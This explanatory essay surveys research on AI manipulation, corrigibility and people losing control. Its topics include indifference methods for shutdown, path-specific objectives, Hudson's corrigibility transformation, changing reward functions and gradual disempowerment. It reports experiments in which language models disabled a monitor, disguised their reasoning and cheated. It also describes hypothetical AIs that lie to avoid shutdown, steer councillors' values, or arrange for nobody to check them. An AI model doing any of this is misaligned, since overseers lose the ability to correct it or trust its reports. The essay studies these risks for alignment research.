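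Carroll and colleagues also suggest checking whether an AI adapts its behaviour to keep its influence when circumstances change. This comes closer to testing whether the AI is trying to steer people. If the councillors stopped caring about running costs, an AI that was trying to steer them towards North might start praising the parking there instead. A treasurer who was only doing the job would keep reporting the costs.

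Many definitions also require covertness, meaning that people are unaware of how the AI is trying to change them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective that is hidden from them. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if they know about it but don't accept it. Guilt trips are an awkward case for these definitions, as Franklin, Tomei and Gorman point out in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), because they can work on people who see exactly what is going on.

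The last idea is harm, which again raises the question of which changes are bad. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation would avoid that question, but it would also classify a program that orders maths exercises to help students learn as manipulative. The program would be useless if it didn't aim to change what students believe, and students can agree to use it for that purpose. So this definition needs an exception for influence that people have asked for.

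### Making an AI indifferent to instructions

Designers could try to remove an AI's incentive to steer people instead of trying to detect bad intentions. An AI that loses reward when a human stops it has a reason to influence whether the human tells it to stop.

Suppose the hospital AI gets a reward of 10 for a night's work and 0 if the council stops it. After an honest report there is an even chance that the council will stop it, so its expected reward is 5. A reassuring lie takes some effort, which lowers the reward to 9, but the council then always lets it carry on, so an AI that maximises its expected reward will lie.

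**Utility indifference** removes this reason by compensating the AI when the human tells it to stop. Carey and Everitt write the compensation as

*E*[*R*ᴺ | *H* = 1] − *E*[*R*ˢ | *H* = 0]

where *R*ᴺ is the reward for the AI's normal task, *R*ˢ is a separate reward for shutting down properly, and *H* is the instruction, with 1 for "carry on" and 0 for "stop". After an honest report the compensation is 10 − 0 = 10. The AI therefore gets 10 whatever the council says, and the lie, at 9, is no longer worth the effort.

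As a side effect, the AI plans as if nobody will ever stop it. It has no reason to look after equipment that matters only during a shutdown, and it may create other AI systems that nobody can stop.

**Causal indifference**, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, corrects this. The AI chooses the policy *π* that maximises

*E*[*R*ᴺ | do(*H* = 1)] + *E*[*R*ˢ | do(*H* = 0)]

As before, "do" means that somebody sets the instruction directly. The AI therefore prepares for both instructions, as if its conduct could not change how likely either one is.

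The next table compares the two methods. The shutdown reward is 0 if everything stops and −100 if anything keeps running. Skipping the report is worth 1 because it gives the AI more time for its other work. Handing the work to a program that nobody can stop is worth 2.

| What the AI does first | Reward if told to carry on | Reward if told to stop | Score under utility indifference | Score under causal indifference |
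|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Tells a reassuring lie | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Reports nothing | 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Reports honestly and hands its work to the unstoppable program | 12 | −100 | 12 | −88 |

Under utility indifference, the AI hands over its work because the compensation cancels the penalty. Under causal indifference, it doesn't hand over its work, but it stops reporting to the council. It acts as if the report could not affect the instruction, so it sees only a downside to reporting and stops without trying to prevent a shutdown.

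Carey and Everitt give an example in which both methods produce an AI that manipulates its overseer. Manipulation raises the AI's task reward even when the instruction is held at "carry on", so removing the incentive to influence the instruction doesn't remove the reason to manipulate. As a side effect of the manipulation, the human sometimes doesn't tell the AI to stop when they want it to, and is worse off on average than if the AI had stopped. Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference can make an AI shutdown instructable, but they have to assume that an indifferent AI will leave its overseer vigilant and be safe to stop.

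### Leaving people's minds out of the plan

An AI might influence things other than instructions to achieve its objective. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, extend the method to things they call "delicate", such as a person's political beliefs. Something is delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and if deliberate influence can easily damage it.

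A path-specific objective gives the AI credit only for effects that don't pass through the delicate part of the world. The AI picks the action *a* with the highest expected value of

*U*(*a*, *Z*₀)

where *U* is the total reward and *Z*₀ is how the delicate part would have turned out if the AI had taken some default action instead. Whatever the AI does to the delicate part in reality, its score doesn't change.

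In their example, an AI earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It gets 1 point for going the long way round and 10 for the short way, but someone is standing on the shorter path, beside a river. An ordinary AI pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. If the person's position is delicate, the AI calculates as if they will stay on the path whatever it does, so it has no reason to move them and goes the long way. It can still respond to where the person is, and takes the short way if they fall in for some other reason.

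This would suit a council whose priorities change. If residents persuaded the councillors to care more about running costs, the AI could take the change into account, but it would gain nothing by causing such a change itself.

Designers still have to choose the default, which is another baseline. They could simulate what a trusted policy would have done, estimate how people's views usually change, or assume those views stay the same. They also have to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision.

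### Scoring actions as if updates would fail

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, applies a related idea to changes in an AI's goal, including shutdown. The method rewards an AI as if it had refused every change at no cost, even when it accepts them. The reward for an action is

*Q*(action, refuse) + *δ* if it accepts changes

where *Q* is the total reward the AI would expect under its original goal and *δ* is a small bonus.

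Suppose an AI has to walk to a target past a square that may shut it down. Going straight and refusing to shut down scores 10. Taking a detour to a button that disables the square scores 9. With a bonus of 1, going straight and accepting shutdown scores 11, more than any alternative. Simpler rules work less well. Banning refusal makes the detour worthwhile, while a large enough reward for shutting down gives the AI a reason to seek a shutdown that nobody would otherwise order.

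Hudson tested this in a simulated world with two such squares, one representing an official shutdown channel and the other an unofficial one. Each had a 90% chance of shutting the AI down, and the AI was supposed to disable only the unofficial one. Over 64 training runs, AIs trained with the transformation accepted official shutdowns in 89% of tests with both squares active and 92% with only the official one active, about as often as the signal came. AIs trained with four other methods always did so in fewer than 10% of tests. When the official square was disabled, the transformed AIs always reached the target.

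In another simulation, an AI collected fruit, and picking supervised unripe fruit could trigger a change to its goal. The transformed AI accepted 95% to 98% of these changes, depending on how much fruit there was, while a standard AI accepted about 5%. An AI that could not refuse the changes learned to avoid supervision. Where fruit was most plentiful, it picked an average of only 0.3 supervised fruits, compared with 5 unsupervised unripe ones. So an AI that obeys every correction may still learn to avoid the people who would correct it.

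In the third experiment, three language models faced coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73% of the time. With a prompt describing the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated in 92% of cases. However, the new prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor," so the experiment shows that they can follow this instruction, but not that they would learn the same restraint from training.

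The method discourages an AI from preventing a change only if doing so has some drawback for the AI. This gap matters more for an AI that talks to people. Walking to a button always takes a few steps, but an AI that is already writing the council's briefing could discourage a shutdown with slightly different wording, at no disadvantage to itself. Hudson recommends ensuring that every way of disrupting the official channel has some drawback for the AI, which would be difficult if the channel depends on what the councillors think.

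### Influence that nobody aims at

Even an AI with no incentive to change people may change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives, which are meant to remove that incentive, on a simulated recommender system that earned a reward for each click. The simulated users were designed to become more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. An ordinary system gradually made their tastes more predictable. When the system had no incentive to change tastes, they still changed, but more slowly, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate.

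People's tastes kept changing, however. An accurate system often shows people their favourite topics, which strengthens those interests whether or not the system has anything to gain. Even random recommendations changed people's tastes somewhat.

Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the delicate thing is also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs might be stable, since people already meet influences from many directions, but perhaps not if the content that interests someone most also happens to radicalise them. Stability is hard to prove because one would have to rule out harm from every kind of ordinary behaviour.

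The council's priorities may not be stable either. Suppose designers treat them as delicate and reward the AI for briefings that are accurate and short. Running costs fit on one line, while the effects of distance need a page of maps, so the AI writes mostly about running costs. After several months, the councillors care mostly about running costs. The AI would have written the same briefings even if the councillors' minds could not be changed. It also leaves out the old rainfall records because they are long, so the council never learns that River floods.

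The law could hold somebody responsible for this without showing that the AI intended it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking at what the AI's designers or users intended, or asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as courts do in negligence cases. Anyone could have predicted that months of reading about costs would affect the councillors. But if foreseeable effects count, whether people have lost control no longer depends on the AI's aim.

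### Can an AI explain something without caring whether people understand?

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, objects that an AI that isn't trying to steer people would be a poor adviser. Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that works like a brain, thinks the most important use of very advanced AI will be to discover important truths and explain them to people. An AI can't explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether its listener ends up understanding it. He wants it to be like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and looks for better ways to clear up the confusion. To do this, the AI has to plan to change what people believe, and their beliefs affect what they want.

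Path-specific objectives illustrate the problem. If the council's beliefs are treated as delicate, the AI has to score its flood report as if those beliefs will turn out the same whatever it writes. A clear explanation then scores no higher than a muddled one for its effect on what the council believes.

One commenter on the post suggests a narrower aim. The AI would try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments, without trying to affect what they concluded. If they understood a powerful argument and dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would not try to get around the prejudice.

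Such an AI would make sure every council member could explain what the flood survey found and how reliable it was. It would go back over anything they had misunderstood, but it wouldn't adjust its explanations to change their votes. It might well foresee that a council that understood the survey would reject River, but foreseeing the vote is different from aiming at it, as with the prediction of the mayor's choice in the sealed envelope.

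This answers much of Byrnes's objection, because an AI that aims at understanding has good reason to explain things well. It leaves two difficulties. The AI has to choose what to explain, and a morning spent on ten well-explained facts about running costs could settle the vote. The council could prevent this by choosing the topics itself or asking for the best case for each site.

The other difficulty is telling disagreement from confusion. If a councillor hears the evidence and still votes for River, she may have misunderstood the risk, or she may think that short journeys justify it. An AI that took every disagreement for confusion would go on explaining until she agreed. To avoid this, it would need a test of understanding other than agreement, such as whether she could describe the risk accurately in her own words.

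Another commenter would let AIs influence people's beliefs only in certain permitted ways, often without looking ahead to the consequences. For instance, an AI could answer a question without considering what people would do with the answer. If it thought they were about to make a mistake, it could leave a note explaining why, but it could not frame the whole discussion to get a different decision. The commenter accepts that the answers might be less useful. For the council this may be a good trade, since a note about the floods would tell it what it most needs to know.

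### What was the AI aiming at?

On this view, the council is in control if the AI reports the floods because it reports everything of similar importance, since it isn't steering the council. Now suppose the AI reports them only to move the vote to North, and would have hidden a flood risk there. The view then implies that the AI has taken control away by steering the council, even though the council has read the same true report and checked it in the same way. It is more natural to say that the council controlled this vote but shouldn't rely on the AI for the next one.

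Whether the loaded shortlist counts as steering depends on why the AI left out Hill. The AI was steering if it omitted Hill because the council would have chosen it, but not if it listed its two highest-scoring sites without considering how anyone would vote. The council loses Hill as an option in both cases, and a councillor who wanted a hospital there would find little comfort in knowing that the AI hadn't intended this.

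The view doesn't explain what is wrong in the case of the indispensable manager. The AI never tried to make the staff forget how to run the building, so on this view it hasn't steered anyone. Causal indifference wouldn't help, because in the version Carey and Everitt analyse, the shutdown reward depends only on whether the AI stops. This AI does stop when told to, and its reward is the same whatever then happens to the patients.

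Unlike the earlier tests, this view can separate the AI from the treasurer in the case of the councillors who come to care more about running costs. The AI is steering them if it chose each briefing for how far it would move them towards North, and would have switched arguments if the one about costs had failed. The treasurer isn't steering them if they would have reported the same costs whichever site was cheapest. A treasurer who was campaigning for North would also be steering the council, though most people would accept this if the treasurer was open about it. But the AI that wrote about costs only to keep its briefings short would have changed the councillors' priorities in the same way without steering them.

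## What if the AI changes what people want?

If an AI changes what people want, they may achieve all their goals and still have lost control, because the goals may no longer be their own. For example, a council that has come to want the hospital site the AI favours will get the hospital it wants. A definition of control that takes people's goals as given offers no way to check whether those goals are still their own.

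Obedience doesn't solve this problem, because the AI still has to know which orders to follow when a person's wishes change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whether the assistant complies or refuses, it disobeys one of her instructions. In a worse version, the assistant has learned that Alice is easier to satisfy if it soothes her worries about her health. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her at the start.

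### A model in which wants can change

Most methods for training AI systems assume that a person has one fixed reward function, which scores everything the AI might do. Carroll and colleagues let it change. In their model the person is always in some "cognitive state" *θ*, which covers anything that affects how they judge the AI, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action *a* can change the person as well as the world:

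*T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*)

This is the chance that the world moves from state *s* to *s*′ while the person's cognitive state moves from *θ* to *θ*′. Each cognitive state has a reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; *θ*), so the same action can score well under one *θ* and badly under another. A situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best under every *θ* the person could reach.

In one example, an AI acts once a day for three days. Each day, it can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it stops, he goes back to normal. Ordinary Bob rates being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being left alone at −100 and being shown more at 100.

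| Whose wants score the AI | Always leaves Bob alone | Always shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob's | 30 | −300 |
| The conspiracy theorist's | −300 | 300 |
| The ones Bob has when the AI acts | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| The ones Bob ends up with | 30 | 300 |

The top two rows disagree completely, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. By the measure in the third row, the AI should convert Bob, even though counting his satisfaction as he goes along looks like a fair compromise. The conversion loses 100 on the first day, and later gains make up for that by the third. Over two days it wouldn't have been worthwhile.

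Carroll and colleagues prove, more generally, that if a permanent change would make a person more satisfied on average than they ever could be without it, an AI that maximizes the sum of their satisfaction at each moment will bring the change about, provided it plans far enough ahead. Suppose a council that cares most about short journeys would get 6 points of satisfaction a year from a hospital at River, but would get 8 a year from one at North if briefings led it to care most about running costs. If the briefings reduce its total by 10 points, an AI that plans for more than five years will give them.

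Making the AI plan less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. Misleading headlines raise people's engagement immediately and erode their trust later, so a short-sighted recommender system has a stronger incentive to use them than a far-sighted one.

### Eight answers to the question of whose wants count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with someone whose wants can change. Another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, helps show where some of these notions fail. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. If his AI assistant encouraged him, he would become a poet and then hate it.

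| Notion of alignment | Which wants score the AI's actions | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's wants at each moment | The AI converts Bob if it has three days |
| Final reward | The wants they end up with | The AI converts Bob even if it has one day |
| Initial reward | The wants they start with | The AI holds people to old wants, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The wants they would have had at each moment without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on those wants, and still makes Derek a poet |
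| Constrained real-time reward | Their wants at each moment, but the AI must leave the development of those wants unchanged | The AI can often do nothing useful |
| Myopic reward | Their present wants, counting only the next step | The AI shows misleading headlines and can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set of wants that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of wants they could come to have, each of which must do at least as well as if the AI did nothing | The AI can often do nothing at all |

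If the AI is scored by the person's initial wants, it can't raise its score by replacing them with ones that are easier to satisfy. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learned his wants, it will keep him one, and make him one again if he loses interest. Derek's initial wants favour a life that changes those wants, so the AI pushes him into that life and keeps him there while he suffers.

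Under simplifying assumptions, some existing systems resemble the notions at the top of the table. Recommender systems that learn from clicks are close to real-time reward. Chatbots that learn from people's ratings of finished answers are close to final reward, which may help explain why they flatter people.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It considers only policies that leave no version of the person worse off than inaction would, and picks one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. It would let the AI report the floods at River, as long as the council would want a hospital that doesn't flood under every set of priorities it might come to hold. It would forbid the briefings that lead the council to choose North, and also a good argument with the same effect, because a council that cared about short journeys would be worse off.

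They also argue that no formula of this kind could be right in every case. Suppose Diana is tired and on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge. Once she has exercised, she is full of energy and wants the AI to nudge her even on days when she is tired. Her numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any rule based only on the numbers must treat them alike.

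This is a strong argument against rules that use only the numbers, but it doesn't exclude a rule that uses other facts, such as whether Diana hired the trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that the example depends on what the model leaves out, and doubt that designers could include everything relevant. They note that people in the model can score the AI's actions but can't directly score a change in their own wants, an omission that matters a great deal for control. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without any theory of which past or future self to obey.

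### Counsel, manipulation and free will

Steven Byrnes doubts that any further facts would give us an exact rule. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that the everyday idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of the mind.

When we watch someone drink coffee, we can't predict each movement of their hand, but we can predict that the coffee will reach their mouth. We explain this by saying they want the coffee. Byrnes thinks we also treat the wanting as a starting point with no cause of its own, and that this is what people ordinarily mean by free will. So if Ahmed presses a button and nobody interfered, we trace the act to his will and look no further. If he presses it because someone lied to him about what it does, we trace the act back to the liar's will and call it manipulation.

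We also go by whether we like the influence. People tend to call it "counsel" if they do and "manipulation" if they don't. Byrnes points out that the famous self-help book *How to Win Friends and Influence People* could have described the same skills much less kindly in its title. He adds that we have to make the judgment before the influence happens, since a brainwashed person is by definition glad to have been brainwashed.

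An AI that understood people very well would find causes behind every decision, such as the hormones that make someone hungry or the conversation that changed their mind. It would not find a will that started from nothing. Byrnes suspects that very capable AIs will come to see people much as someone balancing a pile of rocks sees the rocks, without asking whether the rocks are expressing themselves. His "current guess" is that manipulation, empowerment, corrigibility and several related ideas have no "True Name", or none useful for alignment. He borrows the phrase from the alignment researcher John Wentworth for a definition exact enough to survive an AI's attempts to exploit it.

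### Comparing people with how they would have been

As a stopgap, Max Harms proposed comparing people's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalising any difference. Byrnes objected that this was worse than Harms admitted, because even learning plain facts changes what people want.

Harms replied in the comments that he had meant people's ultimate values, not their plans. The AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, even though they will then no longer want to go there. It must not change how much they care about pigs by telling them harrowing stories about pigs' suffering, unless it has to do so to counteract some other pressure on them. Harms had recently taken a detour because an accident had closed his road home, and learning of the closure changed his route but not his wish to get home.

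Byrnes then added a note to his post saying he might have overstated the objection. He still can't use the idea, because he has no method for giving a brain-like AI a goal as abstract as "change people's plans but not their values".

Harms's distinction handles the flood report easily, because the report changes the council's plan but not its wish for a working hospital. The briefings about running costs are harder to classify. The AI has changed a plan if the councillors care about costs because the savings would pay for nurses, but it has changed a value if they now want a lean budget for its own sake. They may not know which motive they have, and over months the first could easily turn into the second. The rule is also harsh on people who would be glad to learn about the pigs.

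### What people would want after ideal reflection

One could ask what people would conclude if they had unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, instead of what they would have wanted without the AI. The AI would then be giving counsel if it moved them towards those conclusions and manipulating them if it moved them away.

Byrnes thinks it is worth considering an AI that serves the conclusions people would reach after ideal reflection, but he has several doubts. Those conclusions may not be well defined, since a person with infinite time to think might go mad. Even if they were, people might not like them, and some people might never arrive at true beliefs. Such an AI might also refuse correction from people as they are today. And he has no idea how to train a brain-like AI to care about the conclusions of an imaginary person.

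Carroll and colleagues raise similar doubts for different reasons. They class ideal reflection as a privileged reward, a set of wants that somebody has picked as correct. They cite a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, based on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and an older one by the philosopher Roderick Firth, whose ideal observer would have to know everything. Nobody can put a real person in either condition and ask what they want. Even an AI that had the right set of wants for a person might lead the person away from it, as Derek's assistant does when it serves his ambition.

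The test has a further problem as a definition of control. Suppose the council would choose North after ideal reflection, and the AI gets it to vote for North by forging a report. The forgery moves the council towards the choice it would ideally make, so it counts as counsel under the test. Ideal reflection may be a good standard for what people should conclude, but people can reach the right conclusion without having any control over how they got there.

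A commenter on Byrnes's post describes a variation, which he attributes with low confidence to the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. The AI would consider the future selves a person might become under each action it could take, and would act only if those selves collectively approved. Each self would learn from an honest AI what had happened to the others. Suppose an advertisement is so persuasive that anyone who sees it devotes their life to paperclips. Most of the possible selves would never have seen it and would reject the world full of paperclips, so the AI would not show the advertisement.

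This removes much of the AI's power to choose its own judges, and the council's possible selves who never attended the briefings might well outvote those who did. But somebody has to decide how much each self counts. In the commenter's example, one experience would make a person care one unit more about cats relative to dogs, and nothing would push them the other way. If the selves who have had the experience count as much as those who haven't, the person's values should shift by half a unit. A different weighting gives a different answer, and the commenter knows of no neutral weighting.

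### Does Byrnes's conclusion follow?

A concept that begins in a mistake can still have an accurate successor. Byrnes accepts this, and points out that people's intuitions about physics are also wrong in places but correspond fairly well to ideas in real physics. He is pessimistic because he has gone through every proposal he could think of and found none that works. He calls his conclusion a guess, and his search supports that guess, but it can't show that no definition exists.

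Some of the ideas on his list also seem to make sense without an uncaused will. One commenter points out that engineers can describe a system as controlling for something if it pushes an error towards zero, as a thermostat does, though nobody thinks a thermostat has free will. Another describes deception as one party benefiting by spreading falsehoods that predictably lead another to act on wrong beliefs.

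The same is true of a person's control over an outcome. The mayor's vote still decides where the hospital goes, even if an AI can predict it. Byrnes says attainable utility belongs to the mistaken picture because it treats people as free to choose. But Turner's definition only concerns what would happen if someone pursued a different goal, which is no more mysterious than how warm a room would be if somebody turned up the heating.

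These replies all take the person's preferences as fixed. Byrnes has a stronger case when the AI changes the preferences themselves. The councillors who come to care about running costs have no false beliefs, and they would get whatever they voted for. A complete list of the causes of their new priorities would include the AI's briefings, their schooling and trivial influences such as what they ate that day, but it wouldn't show whether any of them was illegitimate.

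Wentworth replied that a True Name for non-manipulation probably exists, although he can't supply it. He suggests that a general intelligence solves a problem by splitting it into smaller ones and assigning them to different parts of itself. Each part could often do better at its own task by taking over the other parts. A mind whose parts did this would never finish anything complicated, so any mind that works must keep its parts from manipulating one another. He guesses that there is a natural way to do this, which people may already use without knowing it.

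Byrnes doubted that minds divide so neatly. Someone who has ten minutes to dry a wet sweater before going out doesn't shrink it in a very hot dryer, because they remember throughout that their wider aim is to look nice. Wentworth answered that people often do get caught up in a small task and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said they notice later and learn from it.

Even if Wentworth is right about minds, his argument may not apply to the council. The parts of a mind serve a larger aim that is already settled, so we can tell when one has gone wrong. A ruined sweater, for example, is a failure because its owner wanted to look nice. But when an AI changes the council's deepest priorities, there may be no larger aim left to check the change against.

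Jacob Cannell argued in 2022 that AI should aim to empower people. Byrnes took him to mean that an AI would learn what it is to avoid being manipulated itself, then apply the lesson to humans. Byrnes was sceptical, because an AI that wants paperclips resists changes to its wants only to avoid ending up with fewer paperclips. Unlike people, it isn't still finding out what it wants. Cannell replied that this wasn't quite his view. He agreed that every approach to alignment is harder because human desires can be manipulated, and said that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way for an AI to empower them. He thinks parents face a similar trade-off with their children. He thereby concedes that a measure of empowerment would not rule out manipulation by itself.

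Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, would replace "manipulation" with the idea of an illegitimate change. People normally expect their future opinions to be better than their present ones, but they make exceptions for opinions they would form while drunk or deceived. Many refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more. Demski admits that he doesn't yet know what makes a change legitimate, and expects the answer to be as complicated as human values. Byrnes found the word helpful, but not exact enough to be a True Name.

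So Byrnes's conclusion seems about right for an AI's influence on what people want, but too broad when applied to control over outcomes. Nobody in the discussion offered a definition that separates good changes in people's values from bad ones, and the closest attempts all rely on someone's judgment about which changes to trust.

### Learning the idea from people

An AI might not need a definition, since people recognise plenty of things that they can't define. Byrnes explored this possibility in an earlier post, *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), with a sketch of an AI that makes paperclips but accepts correction. The AI considers many possible plans and gives each one two scores:

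- how well the plan matches the idea "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips in the universe"
- how well it matches the idea "the humans will remain in control"

The AI then combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average, and picks a plan that does well on both. It would learn the two ideas much as people do, from sources like books and videos. If a plan led to a situation so strange that one of the ideas no longer clearly applied, the AI would lower the plan's score or ask a human. It would have no reason to plan to remove its own concern for human control, because such a plan would score very poorly.

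The word "remain" is essential because an AI that cares only about how things end up can do anything along the way. Suppose the AI could build the hospital faster by locking the council out of every decision for two years and then handing everything back. The humans would "ultimately wind up in control" without remaining in control. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) gives a more alarming example, in which an AI that wants people to be pleased with its answer in the long term would have a reason to take over the world and brainwash them.

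How the AI combines the scores matters just as much. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1 and the AI averages them. A plan that keeps people fully in control but makes few paperclips might score 1 and 0.2, for an average of 0.6. A plan that pushes people aside and makes as many paperclips as possible might score 0.3 and 1, for an average of 0.65, and would win. The designers could insist on a minimum score for control, but the AI would then search for plans that meet the minimum, and some of those might look to the AI like human control when they aren't.

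One commenter on the 2021 post told Byrnes that the proposal was "way too abstract" and that he should write it in mathematics. The commenter argued that if the idea was coherent, Byrnes should be able to describe a toy world and define "the humans remain in control" in it. The commenter added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on corrigibility much harder and more concretely than Byrnes had, without success.

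Byrnes answered that nobody knows how to write such ideas down. "Going to the football game" is a bundle of actions, expectations and associations spread over an afternoon, and people easily plan around it without a formula. He had meant only to rebut the claim that this line of research was doomed, not to offer a finished plan. He had since become somewhat more sceptical of it.

Harms's formula for power supports the commenter's view. Harms could find the formula's flaw because he had written it down, whereas a similar flaw in an idea of control that an AI had learned might stay hidden until the AI acted on it. But he took about a year to find the flaw, so mathematics gives people a chance to find mistakes, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

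### When people's judgment shifts too

An AI that learns from people is learning from something it can change. By 2026 this had become Byrnes's main worry about the approach. He imagines an AI that wants to maximize pleasure and also wants to respect human norms. Immediately filling the universe with matter that feels pleasure would violate those norms, but the AI might get there gradually by shifting the norms a little at a time, without ever intending to manipulate anyone. At each step it would be doing what people approved of by then.

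Byrnes thinks people already behave like this. Those who become good at changing what others want mostly keep doing it, and think of it as inspiration or leadership. An AI that sincerely disliked manipulation could do the same while believing it was giving helpful advice. Byrnes isn't sure how serious the danger is. The part of the AI that cares about norms might notice that the AI was steadily changing human culture and object to it, or it might not.

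One commenter thinks ordinary supervision would be enough. People could tell an obedient AI not to do anything they would consider manipulation, and to report anything that came close. An AI that was fond of pink ponies would then have to admit that it kept describing futures in ways that made ponies sound wonderful, and its users could tell it to stop. Another commenter replied that an AI that wanted ponies enough could arrange for nobody to ask whether it was doing this, or for someone more sympathetic to ask. The supervision therefore works only if the AI cares more about following the instruction than about ponies.

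Designers could try to prevent the drift by having the AI always use the idea of manipulation that people had when it was built. But the AI would then hold people to that idea even after they had found good reasons to think differently. An AI that instead follows people's current idea of manipulation can gain by changing it, as with real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues describe the same choice for wants in general.

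### Asking the council beforehand

Another commenter on Byrnes's post suggests a more modest rule. The AI may correct people's predictions freely, as long as it is honest, but must ask before changing their preferences. The commenter would probably let an AI make salads more enjoyable than burgers, but would want it to ask first.

The numbers for Bob and Diana don't account for consent. If Diana hired the trainer to get her off the sofa, she approved the change in advance, whereas Bob never asked anyone to make him a conspiracy theorist. The councillors agreed to briefings about three sites, but not to let the AI change how much they cared about distance. If such a change requires consent, the AI went too far, even though everything it told them was true. The same briefings would have been acceptable if the councillors had asked it to challenge their priorities. But a treasurer would need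 the same permission, which seems excessive because a treasurer's job is to talk about money.

The rule also depends on people knowing what they are agreeing to. Another commenter notes that some people who consent to therapy or coaching later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them. And an AI that wrote about running costs only because they fit on one line might not foresee that this would change the council's priorities, so it would not ask first.

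## Can people lose control while every AI does as it is told?

People can lose control even if every AI obeys its instructions. Firms and governments may give AI so much of their work that they no longer need most people, and individuals may ask AI for judgments they would do better to make themselves. The danger to whole societies is still a forecast, but researchers have begun to count the conversations in which individuals let AI make judgments for them.

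### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems can't run without people. People steer them deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. People also influence these systems just by being needed. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, the value of everything the country produces, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for more than a century.

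Culture depends on people too. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas by themselves, an idea could thrive while doing people far more harm. Kulveit and colleagues give an early and mostly harmless example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as a moody character called Sydney. News stories and social media posts about Sydney ended up in the data that companies use to train AI, and models from other companies now take on the role after a few lines of prompting.

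This protection is easy to overlook because every society has had it. It works even when rulers and employers are unkind, as long as they need people.

### How a government could stop needing its residents

The route through taxes is the easiest to follow. Suppose a government can spend $10 million on schools that will raise their pupils' future wages by $40 million in total. If it taxes wages at 30%, it gets $12 million back, so it would have a reason to spend the money even if it cared nothing for the pupils.

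Then firms start using AI for most of their work, because AI costs less and firms that refuse to use it lose customers to firms that do. The same schools now raise future wages by only $10 million and bring in $3 million in taxes. The government is no poorer, since it can tax the profits from AI instead, but it now loses money on the schools. Whether it builds them depends on its goodwill and on what voters can make it do.

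Residents who have lost their wages will probably ask for some of the new revenue. If the government agrees, they may live well, but they will depend on its payments, and it will no longer depend on their earnings. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting a burden, because the state has repaired an economic failure but people have become more vulnerable if the state itself fails.

People also have less to bargain with. A strike hardly affects the government's revenue, and if AI does the work of the police and the army, fewer officers are left who could refuse an unjust order. Elections may continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI what the law is, which laws to pass and how to write them. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of that money influencing politicians and voters.

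No AI has disobeyed anyone, and nobody had to plan the result. Switching off one of these systems would change very little, because its owner would buy another. Each system could therefore pass Turner's test of non-obstruction while the residents became steadily less able to get what they want.

People could lose control even while they grow richer. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for cases where people remain comfortable but lose influence. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Wages might give little warning, because in their simplified model wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete.

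### Would people really let this happen?

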